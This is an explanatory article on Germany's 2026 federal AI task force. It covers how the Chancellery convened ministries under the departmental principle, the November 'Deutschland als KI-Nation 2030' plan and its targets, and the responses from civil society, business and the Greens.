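# Germany's federal AI task force of 2026

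## How the task force was set up and how it worked

Germany's AI task force (KI-Taskforce) is a body of federal ministries that the Federal Chancellery, the office of Chancellor Friedrich Merz, convened in July 2026. It first had to take stock of the AI measures already running in the ministries (Bestandsaufnahme), then fit them into one plan. The Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation, or Digital Ministry (BMDS), led the work under its minister, Karsten Wildberger. On 2 November 2026 the government published the outcome, *Deutschland als KI-Nation 2030* ("Germany as an AI nation 2030"), with 18 key measures and a set of targets for 2030.

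Much of the later argument about that plan goes back to what the Chancellery asked for at the start and whom it invited.

### The July reports

The public first heard of the task force on 1 July 2026, when the news organisation Politico quoted from a letter of invitation to the state secretaries of several ministries. State secretaries are the officials or politicians who rank directly below a minister. Politico also had the agenda for a first meeting, which it described in its professional newsletter on technology and AI. Two German news agencies passed the story on, and dpa-AFX (2026) reported in *'Politico': Bundesregierung will KI-Taskforce einsetzen* that the government wanted an overview of the AI measures under way in its ministries.

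The Chancellery had already decided to set up the task force, according to *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce*, a report by the news agency dts that Unternehmen-Heute published. The Chancellery wanted a comprehensive stocktake first, and wanted the measures aligned with one another by October. It justified the hurry by citing technological and geopolitical developments "of the last weeks and months", which in its view had shown how much AI mattered for the security and competitiveness of Germany and Europe. It wrote that the government had to coordinate with clearer goals, pool its resources and run its AI policy more efficiently to become an "AI nation" sooner.

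Read literally, the assignment only required the ministries to write down what they were doing and coordinate it. In the passages the agency quoted, the Chancellery did not ask for new programmes or offer money for any.

The agenda for the first evening was wider than that, though. It listed an overview of the state of AI, a stocktake from each ministry, AI questions in foreign and security policy, and the concept for an AI security institute. The institute, which did not exist yet, would be a state body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and failures.

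### Why ministries need a task force to agree

The federal government needed a special body to find out what it was doing partly because Article 65 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, divides authority within the government. The chancellor sets the general guidelines of policy. Within those guidelines, each minister runs their own ministry independently and on their own responsibility, which is known as the departmental principle (Ressortprinzip). If ministers disagree, the cabinet decides as a whole.

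A chancellor can therefore declare AI a priority, but cannot instruct an official in the research ministry to redirect a funding programme. The digital minister has even less power, because he or she ranks equally with the other ministers. The ministries' procedural rules also require whoever drafts a proposal to clear it with every other ministry it affects before it reaches the cabinet, so one ministry that objects can delay it for a long time.

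Coalition politics further weakens the chancellor's guideline power. Merz's CDU/CSU bloc governs with the Social Democrats (SPD), and a chancellor who openly overrules a partner's minister puts the coalition at risk. Chancellors therefore rarely invoke the power. It made national headlines in October 2022 when Chancellor Olaf Scholz used it to keep three nuclear power plants running for a few more months, after ministers from two other parties had failed to agree.

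German governments nearly always negotiate below the level of ministers. The state secretaries already meet in the Chancellery on Mondays to prepare the cabinet session on Wednesday. A task force with one state secretary per ministry applies the same method to a single subject.

AI fits awkwardly into this system because so many ministries have a claim on it. The economics, research and labour ministries jointly wrote the first national AI strategy in 2018. The federal government's current research and technology programme, the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, has its own AI roadmap, and the implementing partners for just one of its milestones include those three ministries, the Länder (Germany's 16 states) and the EU. Economics Minister Katherina Reiche wrote the foreword to the final report of another body, the Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, a commission on competition and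 AI. Its recommendations range from making the state a reliable first customer for AI products to lowering energy costs, and several would need other ministries to act.

Chancellor Merz's Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation, where ministers meet with outside experts, also discussed AI at its first meeting, on 6 November 2025, and again at its second (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2026).

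Even on the humdrum question of how officials may use chatbots, the ministries go their own ways. Members of parliament from the Left party asked about this in the summer of 2026, and the Bundesregierung (2026), the federal government, answered in a letter of 30 July that common guidelines exist but that ministries and agencies can add rules of their own. The annex to the answer shows that they have:

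- The finance ministry lets its staff use Kipitz, the federal administration's in-house AI platform. It allows public AI services only for publicly available data and without a login.
- The customs administration, which belongs to the finance ministry's own portfolio, permits only AI systems prescribed for its specialist work.
- The housing ministry's rules deal with Kipitz and nothing else.
- The research ministry has a policy that distinguishes external services, federal services and models it hosts itself.

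The government referred the questioners to a public online register for an overview of the AI systems in use. Its answer is only indirect evidence, because it concerns rules about office software, while the task force's stocktake concerned policy measures. Still, if ministries in the same government regulate chatbots this differently, it is easy to believe that nobody had a complete list of their funding programmes, institutes and legislative plans for AI.

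Merz's government had created the Digital Ministry in May 2025 partly to end this sort of fragmentation. A year later, the opposition Greens were not satisfied. In the questions that led to the Bundesregierung's *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), they argued that the digital transformation needed coherent direction from the state. The Chancellery came close to conceding this point for AI when it requested better coordination in its July letter.

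### Chancellery or National Security Council

Accounts differ on whether the task force got its mandate from the Chancellery or from the National Security Council (Nationaler Sicherheitsrat), a committee of ministers chaired by the chancellor.

The CDU/CSU and SPD agreed to create the Council in their coalition agreement of 9 April 2025, which the digital industry association Bitkom (2025) quotes. They wanted to develop an older committee, the Federal Security Council, into a body inside the Chancellery that would coordinate the main questions of security policy, work on strategy and foresight, and produce a shared assessment of the situation. These tasks were to be carried out within the departmental principle, which means that ministers who sit on the Council remain in charge of their own ministries, as they do in cabinet.

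Several cabinet ministers belong to the National Security Council, and the head of the armed forces and the chiefs of the intelligence services attend as permanent guests. Like its predecessor, it meets in secret, according to the government's spokesman, Stefan Kornelius, quoted in Stefan Braun's article *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat wird wie Vorgänger-Gremium geheim tagen*. In the summer of 2026 there was still disagreement over who should run it. *Der „Faktor Mensch“ im Nationalen Sicherheitsrat* (Meyer and Neumann, 2026) recommended a national security adviser to head the Council and its staff unit. By August, politicians from the CDU and the Greens were open to the idea, according to the news report *CDU und Grüne fordern Stärkung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrats* (2026).

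On 8 June 2026 the Council assessed what advanced AI models meant for cybersecurity in Germany and decided to found the AI security institute, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat will KI-Sicherheitsinstitut gründen*. The institute is supposed to bring together the state's capacity to analyse modern AI models and to exchange more information with its counterparts abroad. On 6 July the Council discussed a "strategic approach" to advanced models, but Kornelius gave no further details, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *"Nationaler Sicherheitsrat" berät über Ukraine und KI*.

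Neither of these two reports mentions a task force. The dates also cast some doubt on the view that the Council commissioned it. The July session came four days after the task force first met, so a mandate from the Council would have to date from the June session or earlier, or from a decision between sessions. In June Kornelius announced the institute and a review of the laws that secure supplies in a crisis, and it would be a little strange to publicise those but not a coordination exercise among ministries. The Council meets in secret, however, so it may have commissioned the task force without announcing it.

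The Chancellery is more likely than the Council to have set up the task force. According to dts, the Chancellery made the decision. The invitation went to the state secretaries, and the first meeting was in the Chancellery's building. The competing version most likely arose because the two bodies overlap so much. Merz chairs the Council, its staff unit has been under a Chancellery department head since June, and the institute that the Council had ordered was on the task force's first agenda three and a half weeks later. One plausible sequence is that the Council put advanced AI at the top of the government's list in June and the Chancellery then made it a job for all the ministries. Which body set up the task force makes little difference to its powers, because under Article 65 neither could have given it authority over a minister's programmes.

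### From the first meeting to the Digital Summit

The task force first met on the evening of Thursday, 2 July 2026, in the Chancellery. Every federal ministry was to send one state secretary. This included the ministries for research, economics and labour, which had long-standing AI programmes, as well as ministries that rarely feature in debates about AI, such as those for housing and development aid.

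Below the state secretaries, specialists from the ministries were to do the detailed work in groups. The plan that Unternehmen-Heute published on 1 July had five of them:

- Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time
- AI security (KI-Sicherheit; the German word covers both safety and security)
- AI infrastructure
- AI and society
- AI application

The Digital Ministry had a seat in all five groups and coordinated them, which is about as much influence as a lead ministry can get under the departmental principle. It could see everything the groups produced and keep them to the timetable, but it could not make another ministry drop or change a measure.

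Later accounts of the task force differ from the July plan in counting six working groups. The sixth may have been added after work began. The accounts also name the leader, which the plan did not, as Markus Richter, a state secretary in the Digital Ministry, and add that the ministries agreed in October on a joint report.

The Chancellery wanted a short interim report by the end of August and the groups' results by the end of September, 90 days after the first meeting and with the summer holidays in between. The measures were to be aligned in October, and the government was to have what the planners called a "stringent" AI set-up by the Digital Summit in November. Three months is enough time to collect and compare the ministries' existing programmes but very little time to design new ones, and anything that costs money has to go through the finance ministry and then parliament.

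*Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), an analysis by the Berlin digital rights organisation Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, describes the task force as made up exclusively of ministries and counts this among the plan's weaknesses. No companies, researchers, civil society groups or Länder are reported to have taken part. The absence of the Länder matters in practice because they run the schools, most of the universities and a large part of the public administration. The Chancellery's letter offers a fairly innocent explanation, which is that if the purpose is to sort out what federal ministries are doing, it makes sense to invite only them. That explanation is reasonable for a stocktake but less convincing for a plan that covers the whole country up to 2030.

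The government released the November report at the Digital Summit (Digital-Gipfel), held in Berlin on 2 and 3 November 2026, where Wildberger presented it. The summit is the federal government's regular conference on digital policy for ministers, companies, researchers and associations. *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* (Hesse, 2026) reported on the first day that the cross-ministry task force had produced 18 key measures with measurable goals. The Digital Ministry published the full report on its website.

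Chancellor Merz also spoke there. He described an "epochal change" that was shifting power and resources on a huge scale, and said politics had to respond to it thoughtfully and on the basis of values. In *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary for the digital rights news site netzpolitik.org, Leisegang (2026) called this a brief moment of reflection at an event otherwise about economic growth and the use of data.

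In *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag*, an article in the public-sector newspaper Behörden Spiegel, Menzel (2026) describes the document as the task force's first joint roadmap. In that sense, the ministries gave the Chancellery what it had asked for by agreeing on a common text by the date of the summit.

The task force's first assignment was a stocktake, which the first news reports presented as its whole purpose. Neither the stocktake, which the ministries compiled in the summer, nor the interim report planned for August seems to have been published as a separate document. The finished plan of November is public but does not include the stocktake, so readers have to work out from older strategies, budgets and announcements which of the 18 key measures were already under way on 2 July.

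## What the task force's report contains

The November report sets out how the government wants to make Germany a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030 and narrow the gap with the United States and China, according to the news report *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026). The government uses "sovereign" loosely to mean AI that Germany or Europe can use and control without depending on one foreign supplier.

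### The starting position

The government expects the next year and a half to decide whether Germany keeps up in the global AI race, according to the dpa-AFX story *Zeitfenster schließt sich bald* ("window of opportunity closing soon", 2026). Hesse gives the period as 12 to 18 months and adds that the government thinks Germany has to turn its strengths in research and industry into commercial applications faster in that time.

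The report's introduction, as summarised by the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, gives three reasons for urgency. The United States and China are mobilising more investment for computing infrastructure than the EU's entire annual budget. AI is moving too fast for the state, its citizens and most companies. If Germany fails to master and shape the technology, others will determine the country's course.

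The critical period, counted from November 2026, ends between November 2027 and May 2028, while the current government should still be in office. The target year of 2030 falls after the parliamentary term ends, so a later government will be accountable for the final results.

### The measures

The plan calls for more computing power and capable AI models, but it focuses mainly on getting the technology into wide use, according to Menzel. The fields of action that Hesse lists largely match the working groups planned in July. The exception is talent, which had no group of its own among those planned, though the sixth group may have dealt with it.

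The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie names many of the projects in the document and considers most of them old plans. It does not separate the 18 key measures from the rest. The projects it names fit into the fields of action roughly as follows.

The government wants AI to spread through companies and public administration. For industry, the report includes Plattform Industrie 4.0, an existing network in which government, companies, unions and researchers work on digitally connected manufacturing. It also includes data spaces, which are common rules and technical standards that let companies share data without handing it all to one central operator. For example, a manufacturer could use a data space to train a maintenance model on data from many factories.

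On infrastructure, the report draws on the government's data centre strategy and on "gigafactories", the EU's name for very large computing centres meant for training AI models. The ministries also want to diversify semiconductor supply chains. Some of the listed funding programmes are Important Projects of Common European Interest (IPCEIs), which EU countries may subsidise more generously than the usual state-aid rules allow.

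The government wants to secure access to the most advanced AI models available worldwide while supporting European models, specialised industrial models, and research into new kinds of AI and chips.

**Security.** The ministries jointly back the plan to build up the AI security institute that the government announced in June. They also list the implementation of EU cybersecurity laws. Hesse reports that people are to keep control of the AI systems they use.

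**Talent.** Germany is supposed to train AI specialists, attract them from abroad and keep them. One measure would make it easier for skilled workers to immigrate.

**Society.** The government wants people to be able to use AI safely and share in its benefits. The whole plan is officially framed around society, but hardly any of the listed measures address it. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie describes the list as clearly focused on industrial policy.

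Some projects cut across these fields, such as partnerships with individual countries and a number of smaller funding programmes.

### From a target to a measure

The ministries agreed on goals, indicators and measures. An indicator is a quantity the government will track, and its target value is the level the quantity should reach by 2030.

Data centres illustrate how an indicator, a target value and a measure fit together. On 7 May 2026, two months before the task force met, Wildberger gave a speech reviewing the Digital Ministry's first year. He announced that Germany would double its data centre capacity by 2030 and quadruple the part used for AI (Bundesregierung, *zur Zwischenbilanz des BMDS nach einem Jahr*, 2026). The indicator is AI data centre capacity, and the target value is four times the starting level. The measure is the data centre strategy, which Wildberger named as the means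 of reaching the target and the task force later included in its report. The gigafactories would also add AI data centre capacity.

Meeting both goals would double AI's share of German data centre capacity, because total capacity would double while AI capacity quadrupled. Over five years, AI capacity would have to grow by about 32 percent a year and total capacity by about 15 percent.

Another goal for 2030, from the research ministry's AI roadmap of May 2026, is for Germany to generate 10 percent of its economic output using AI (BMFTR 2026). This is much harder to measure because it depends on what counts as output generated using AI. If a carmaker uses AI to inspect its welds, a statistician could count the value of the whole car or only what the inspection system contributes, and the two methods would give very different results.

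The task force is to stay in place and follow up on the plan. Its state secretaries will meet at least once a quarter, Hesse reports, and a monitoring process will track progress so that they can adjust the measures if necessary. For data centres, this would mean comparing the capacity in operation with the growth needed to reach the 2030 goal, and changing the strategy if construction falls behind.

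## What the government and its critics say

The government defends its plan mainly with an argument about time. Most critics agree that AI matters and that Germany depends too much on American suppliers, but they doubt the plan will change much. Several think the government considered how fast Germany should adopt AI without first asking for what purpose.

### The government's case

In his keynote at the Digital Summit on 2 November, Chancellor Merz defined AI as automated problem-solving ability, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026). Leisegang quotes him as expecting AI to solve problems more and more automatically in every field of research and every part of society. The task force hopes that AI will revive slow economic growth, help an ageing society work more efficiently and make up for the shortage of skilled workers. If AI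 is this widely useful, falling behind in it would hurt Germany much more than falling behind in a single industry, because every sector that could have used AI would lose out.

According to *Zeitfenster schließt sich bald*, the government's deadline of 12 to 18 months is based on the belief that the gap with the United States and China keeps growing, even though Germany starts from a strong position in research. A gap becomes more expensive to close as it widens, and companies that have built their work around a foreign supplier's model will find it hard to switch.

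Leisegang is sceptical of the deadline, which is probably the weakest part of the argument. A gap can widen steadily without reaching a particular month after which it is too late to catch up. The rest of the argument does not depend on the deadline.

Chancellor Merz tied all this to independence. He said Germany can only be sovereign if it is a front-runner, and that it must be able to control technologies independently and securely along the whole value chain. He also asked who will be able to shape the technological foundations of their own freedom. Merz accepts that German companies will use foreign models until Germany's own are good enough, because they have to stay competitive. A machine builder that gives up the best available model on principle may lose orders to a competitor that uses it, without making Germany any more independent.

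The speech was not only about speed. Merz said that AI policy is social policy and that people should be at its centre. The Rhein-Zeitung's *Merz: KI muss sich an menschlichen Werten orientieren* (2026) reported that the chancellor saw no reason for haste at any price and pointed to the pace of human life. On the same day, dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung wirbt für Tempo im KI-Wettlauf* (2026) had Merz campaigning for more speed in Germany and Europe. The two messages are compatible if Merz wants to build computing capacity quickly and take more care over how people use it. Critics see a contradiction, partly because the targets for 2030 are nearly all about how much AI Germany uses and produces:

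- At least 80 percent of large companies and 55 percent of small and medium-sized ones should use AI.
- The number of AI start-ups should triple.
- 90 percent of federal agencies should have at least one AI application for their core tasks.

The government's last argument is for coordination, which the Chancellery hoped would speed up its work. A single ministry can hold up a proposal, so it does help if the state secretaries have already agreed on the goals. This is also the best answer to the complaint that the plan contains little new, because a government that is slow to finish its projects may gain more from finishing them than from starting others. There is some evidence for this. A month before the summit, Bitkom's *Digitalpolitik* (2026) counted 59 percent of the government's digital policy projects as begun and only 14 percent as completed.

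### Team Yes and Team No

Digital minister Wildberger made the case more bluntly than the chancellor, saying on the first day of the summit that Germany would only manage its "comeback" if it embraced AI. In a keynote the next day, he divided the German debate into a "Team Yes" and a "Team No" and invited everyone to join Team Yes, Menhard (2026) reports in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* for the Catholic news agency KNA.

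The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie gives the fullest account of the reasoning. Members of Team Yes believe that Germany can secure prosperity, growth, sovereignty and democracy, and get its values respected, only if it masters AI itself. They therefore think it has to accelerate now to have the chance to take care of everything else later.

The argument depends on the word "later". Wildberger can accept that AI does harm and still claim that a country without its own technology will have no say in how to limit that harm, so the technology has to come first. Europe's experience of trying to regulate American platforms after they had become dominant gives this argument some force.

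But the same example can support the other side, because Europe found those platforms hard to regulate after starting late, when people and businesses already relied on them. The Zentrum says Team No would ask in which direction Germany should accelerate and whether it has to imitate the American model regardless of the consequences. Team No would also ask whether AI might directly endanger some of the goals it is meant to serve, and whether society should set limits from the beginning. If AI weakens democratic debate while raising growth, for instance, a government that postpones the problem may find it harder to solve.

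Wildberger's yes-or-no division describes the debate poorly. According to Menhard, the minister puts people in Team No if they point to risks or ask whether AI does what its makers promise. Many of these people want Germany to use AI. The Greens have asked for a large European investment programme, and the Open Source Business Alliance represents companies that would like to sell more open-source software, including AI. They disagree with the minister about conditions, which a yes-or-no question leaves out. Wildberger also wants to bring people along, according to Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026), whose headline pairs speed with trust, and sorting doubters into an opposing team seems an odd way to do that.

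### The objections from civil society

The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie calls the November report "more report than real strategy" and describes it as the ministries talking to themselves. The Zentrum argues that the measures hardly match the problem, even if one accepts the government's account of the global race. Many were already planned, and the new ones so far lack money or legal force. The Zentrum concludes that the plan falls short of what both civil society and business expected.

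This objection is strong because it rests on the government's own standard. Merz and Wildberger can answer it by showing that coordination achieves more than it seems to, or that the money is coming, but repeating how urgent the situation is only makes a modest plan look worse.

The Zentrum is most puzzled by how little the ministries wrote about European law. It cites the AI Act, which sets rules for AI systems according to their risk; the Digital Markets Act, which restrains very large online platforms; and the Cloud and AI Development Act. It thinks these laws could do a lot to shape the use of AI and asks what the government wants to do with them. The ministries did include the implementation of EU cybersecurity laws in their plan, which weakens a possible reply that a plan for federal ministries is the wrong place for laws made in Brussels.

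Leisegang thinks the government has a policy on European law, but the wrong one. The government wants to loosen the EU's data protection rules so that AI companies can train their models on personal data. In Leisegang's view, this contradicts two aims of Merz's speech. Weaker data protection helps the dominant American and Chinese companies most, which makes independence harder to achieve, and it takes rights away from the people Merz wanted to put at the centre. German companies may also gain from looser rules, but if they gain less than their larger rivals, they will fall further behind, and the plan was meant to close that gap.

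#### What AI is for

Other critics objected more to the summit than to the document. Kai Dittmann, head of policy at the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights organisation, told Menhard that an event almost entirely about AI left too little room for ordinary questions about digital government, such as whether people can reach a public office online, whether it protects their privacy when they do, and whether they can find reliable information. An agency can meet the government's target by using one AI application for a core task and still do badly on all of these.

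Dittmann also asked who benefits from AI, and said the main answers should not come from chief executives on a publicly funded stage. Civil society groups were scarce at the summit. Menhard writes that the organisers either did not invite them or moved them to side events. According to Leisegang, their absence meant that the environment, work, education and consumer protection came up only at the margins, if at all.

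Jutta Horstmann spoke to Menhard for the Open Source Business Alliance, the association of companies that work with open-source software. Horstmann thinks it is right for society to deal with AI and for politicians to steer it. In Horstmann's view, however, the summit had hardly any content and no positive vision of how AI could serve society. It could have opened a debate about what Germany does and does not want to use AI for, and about how to protect democracy, security and the planet from the harm AI can do. Horstmann said that simply demanding more AI only produces justified scepticism and fear. Wildberger should take this seriously, even as a member of Team Yes, because an adoption target is hard to reach if people distrust the technology.

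Menhard also argues that AI at best speeds up existing processes, including their mistakes, so anyone who expects it to improve everything is assuming that things were already going right and were merely too slow. This is too sweeping a claim about AI in general, since a good system can also catch errors that people miss, but it is a sensible warning to public offices. If a form requires information that nobody needs, an office should drop the question before it buys software to process the answers.

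#### What "sovereign" means

The summit's motto promised "secure, sovereign and competitive AI", but Menhard writes that neither Wildberger nor other members of the government explained what they meant by "sovereign". It could mean language models developed in Europe, or open-source models, whose country of origin would matter much less.

Horstmann prefers the second meaning and believes that only open-source models and applications give users full control. One reason is that the big suppliers have built their models into the programs, platforms and operating systems people already use, so customers get the AI along with those products. Horstmann's members would profit if the government took this advice, but that does not make the point about bundling wrong.

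Menhard cites the Sovereign Technology Alliance, a German-Canadian partnership, as an example of how loosely the word "sovereignty" can be used. Menhard writes that the main development under the alliance so far is that Cohere, a Canadian company that keeps its models closed, bought the German AI start-up Aleph Alpha. This is a gain under a loose definition of sovereignty, because it gives Germany a partner outside the United States, but not under Horstmann's definition.

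The Zentrum more fundamentally doubts Merz's approach of using foreign models now and developing European ones for later. It argues that German governments have done much the same for decades while dependence on American companies kept growing. It adds that Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, promised a new start on digital sovereignty in 2025 and that little has changed since. The Zentrum liked the moral seriousness of Merz's speech and suspects that the speechwriter had read *Magnifica humanitas*, the papal encyclical on AI. It recommends that conservatives also read the encyclical's passage on how small, very influential groups, which the Zentrum calls "Big Tech", can steer information and the economy to their own advantage.

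### What business wants

The big business associations had said what they wanted well before the November report. They share Wildberger's impatience, and some of their demands would also please the Zentrum.

Companies have reason to hurry. In *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), a survey that the digital association Bitkom published in September, 57 percent of companies used AI, almost three times as many as two years earlier. Nine out of ten thought they were only at the beginning, and one in three saw AI as a threat to their existence. Bitkom has also called on the state to prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in nearly all mental abilities.

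Bitkom wants more funding as well as coordination. *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* (Bitkom, May 2025) makes ten recommendations, starting with more funding for the national AI strategy and a second strategy for getting companies to apply the technology. In the short version, Bitkom (2025) asked the government to combine its existing funding programmes, cut their paperwork, check which give the best value and then expand the successful ones. Bitkom (2026) added in a February position paper on industrial AI that new programmes should build on existing ones to avoid duplication. It also wanted help with data centres and easier access to public computing capacity.

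The task force's assignment fits the part about bundling quite well, since the ministries cannot merge overlapping programmes until they know which ones they have. For the same reason, companies may mind less than the Zentrum does if many of the measures are old, though they would mind if the old programmes continued separately under a new heading. The trade paper ZfK raised the question of money in a headline about the plan, "18 Maßnahmen ohne Preisschild" ("18 measures without a price tag").

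Business and civil society want opposite things on regulation. Bitkom has asked for transition periods in the AI Act and wants the rules for high-risk AI in certain regulated products moved into the laws for those industries, so that companies do not have to apply the AI Act directly. The DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the chambers of industry and commerce, complains that companies are overwhelmed by bureaucratic duties and unsure how data protection law fits with the EU's Data Act, which governs access to data. It asks for clear, workable rules, advice for smaller firms and easier access to publicly funded data. Rules can be both clear and strict, so the DIHK and the digital rights groups could agree on more than their public statements suggest.

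Before a cabinet retreat in August, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, said that digitalisation only delivers its benefits if the government makes it a political priority and stops treating it as one cross-cutting topic among many (Bitkom, 2026). A task force of all the ministries could help or hinder this, because it brings AI to every state secretary's attention but leaves it competing with their other work.

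### The Greens' alternative

The Greens' motion in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, is *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, 2026). It is dated 2 July 2026, the day the task force first met, and is therefore a rival programme that could not have been a response to the November report. Lenhard and colleagues begin with a shock from the previous month, when, they write, the US government put the newest models of the American company Anthropic under export controls and foreign users lost access. They conclude that Europe cannot rely entirely on individual suppliers from elsewhere and needs "AI made in Europe".

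The motion has 15 demands with three aims: stronger European AI companies, wide use of AI across the economy, and citizens who can use it safely and independently. Much of this resembles what the ministries agreed four months later. The Greens also want specialised models for industry, shared industrial data, easier immigration for AI specialists and continued use of the IPCEI funding scheme. They think Germany's best chance is smaller models that draw on its industrial data and know-how, partly because these need less computing power.

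The Greens differ from the government most clearly on digital dependence. Both use the word Bestandsaufnahme (stocktake), but the task force's stocktake is a list of measures, while the Greens want a list of Germany's digital dependencies. They want the government to record which public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure rely on which AI from abroad, and then present measures with binding deadlines for reducing the critical cases. It is hard to see how ministers could judge the task force's list of measures without knowing how big the problem is.

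The Greens also want public bodies to become anchor customers for trustworthy European and open-source AI, meaning large, reliable early buyers that help a young company win others. Smaller firms would get a temporary voucher for approved AI applications if someone completes a short course in using them. Start-ups would get reserved shares of publicly funded computing capacity. They would also get a decision within four weeks when they apply to test a product in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under relaxed rules.

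On data centres, the Greens want expansion to follow solid estimates of demand so that new capacity does not stand idle. They would tie it to renewable energy, the use of waste heat and strict protection of water. Their approach is more cautious than Wildberger's promise to quadruple AI capacity by 2030, and could be slower. The Greens do not say how much delay they would accept.

The Greens focus much more on work and rights than the government does, if the Zentrum is right that the ministries' measures hardly address society. They want employees to have binding co-determination rights where AI directs their work, rates their performance or prepares personnel decisions. They would also close gaps in unemployment insurance for project workers and the solo self-employed, and have the government monitor whether AI shifts income from wages to capital, which would affect the social insurance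 funds as well as pay. They see regulation as a market advantage, since customers may prefer AI they can trust, and want the AI Act implemented quickly and practically, with strong, independent supervisors.

The motion has some of the weaknesses that critics see in the government's plan. Only the first demand includes a sum, at least 100 billion euros over the coming years for AI and the technologies and infrastructure it needs. The Greens want Germany to push for this in the EU's next long-term budget, where the other member states also have a say. They don't say how much the vouchers, the training or the universities' computing capacity would cost. The coalition has the votes to reject the motion, and even if the Bundestag passed it, the resolution would not legally bind the government.

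### The facts in dispute

The government and its critics disagree partly about values, such as how much privacy Germany should give up for faster growth and who should profit from AI. Monitoring will not settle those questions, but the two sides also make claims that can be tested against evidence.

The government says a joint plan moves its AI policy forward, while the Zentrum sees mostly old projects with a new label. Comparing the measures with earlier strategies would show whether the task force added anything to what the ministries were already doing.

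The government expects to meet its targets by 2030 through coordination and regular monitoring. Its critics say this approach lacks funding and legal force, so it matters whether the targets can be met without new money or binding obligations.

Merz wants German companies to use the best foreign models while Europe develops its own. The safety of this approach depends on whether the plan secures access to the leading models, which a foreign government or supplier can cut off, and deals with the risks of the models themselves.

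## Whether the report adds to what ministries were already doing

Germany had plenty of AI plans before July 2026. The Chancellery concluded that somebody had to collect them and fit them together. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie thinks the ministries then mostly republished them, and that many measures are new only in that they now count as AI policy. Both could be right, because the government may have badly needed a stocktake and still got little out of it.

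According to Hesse, the task force recorded what the ministries were already doing and identified where more was needed. If so, its report should contain some new measures as well as a better-organized list of existing ones.

### The plans that already existed

By the time the state secretaries first met, the federal government had at least six documents that set out what to do about AI.

| Plan | Responsible | Date | Standing |
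|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | Economics, research and labour ministries | November 2018 | Cabinet decision |
| Update of the strategy | The same three ministries | December 2020 | Cabinet decision |
| AI action plan | Research ministry | November 2023 | One ministry's plan |
| Hightech Agenda Deutschland | Research ministry in the lead | July 2025 | Cabinet decision |
| Final report on competition and AI | Commission set up by the economics ministry | April 2026 | Advice to the government |
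| AI roadmap of the Hightech Agenda | Research ministry, with other ministries as partners | May 2026 | Working plan |

The Digital Ministry's data centre strategy came on top of these, as did the EU's programmes and whatever the Länder were doing.

The 2018 strategy came with 3 billion euros for the years up to 2025. The government wanted to make Germany and Europe a leading location for AI, keep the technology responsible and useful to the public, and anchor it in society through a broad debate. Two years later the Bundesregierung (2020) raised the sum to 5 billion. The update called AI a key technology with great potential for growth and productivity. It promised to strengthen safe and trustworthy AI, and to support civil society networks and involve them in developing AI for the common good. Apart from the promise about civil society, much of this would also fit in a speech at the 2026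 Digital Summit.

Joint planning then lapsed under Olaf Scholz's government, which took office in December 2021 and never updated the strategy, even though ChatGPT's release a year later made parts of it look dated. Instead, the research ministry wrote its own action plan in 2023, counting 50 AI measures already running and announcing at least 20 more. If one ministry had 50 measures, it was reasonable for the Chancellery to ask for a list covering every ministry.

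Under Merz, planning resumed in several parts of the government at once. The cabinet adopted the Hightech Agenda in July 2025 and named AI as one of its six key technologies. The research ministry followed with an AI roadmap. Meanwhile, the economics ministry had its own commission on competition and AI.

The Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz wanted the government to spend the defence budget in ways that encourage innovation, and to develop life sciences and health care as a model field for AI. It also wanted simpler permits and a rethink of two state-backed investment funds, the Deutschlandfonds and the Wachstumsfonds Deutschland II. The economics minister would need the defence, health and finance ministers to carry all this out.

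In the short version of its recommendations, hosted by the IT company T-Systems, the commission itself warned against fragmentation and asked the federal government, the Länder and the municipalities to work together. The industry association Bitkom had asked for an updated AI strategy with measurable goals and central coordination even earlier, in May 2025, more than a year before the task force met. The news report *Deutschland als KI-Nation* (2026) described the coalition's aim in July as coordinating AI policy better within the government, which Bitkom had already requested.

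However, the government already claimed to be coordinating. Its research policy report, the *Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation 2026* (2026), describes the Hightech Agenda as linking policy fields across ministries and seeking to synchronise them with the activities of the Länder and the EU. The Hightech Agenda Deutschland roadmap partly supports this claim. For each milestone, it gives a deadline, a description, indicators and the partners responsible for the work, who often come from several ministries. Officials who write such a table together almost certainly know about each other's programmes.

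The ministries had therefore coordinated within individual plans, but nobody had reconciled the plans with one another, and the ministries had no agreed goal to reconcile them with. According to Grams IT's *KI-Nation 2030* (2026), a critical post on a private blog, the 2025 coalition agreement declared that Germany should become an "AI nation" without defining the term, and the ministries concede in the November report that they had lacked a common understanding of it. To that extent, the case for a stocktake looks sound, but it is less clear that the job required a new body, since the state secretaries were already meeting every Monday.

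### The OECD's review and what has changed since

The last thorough outside review of German AI policy predates the task force. The OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares their policies, published its *OECD-Bericht zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland* while Scholz was still chancellor. The report drew on data and interviews with key figures in German AI, and aimed to compare Germany with other countries and measure progress on the national AI strategy.

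On coordination, the review is most useful for the history it covers. Germany was one of the first countries to have a national AI strategy, and the government followed it with an interim report in 2019 and the update in December 2020. That update was still the current government-wide version when the OECD carried out its evaluation more than three years later, a long time in AI. The three ministries had stopped updating the plan they had agreed on.

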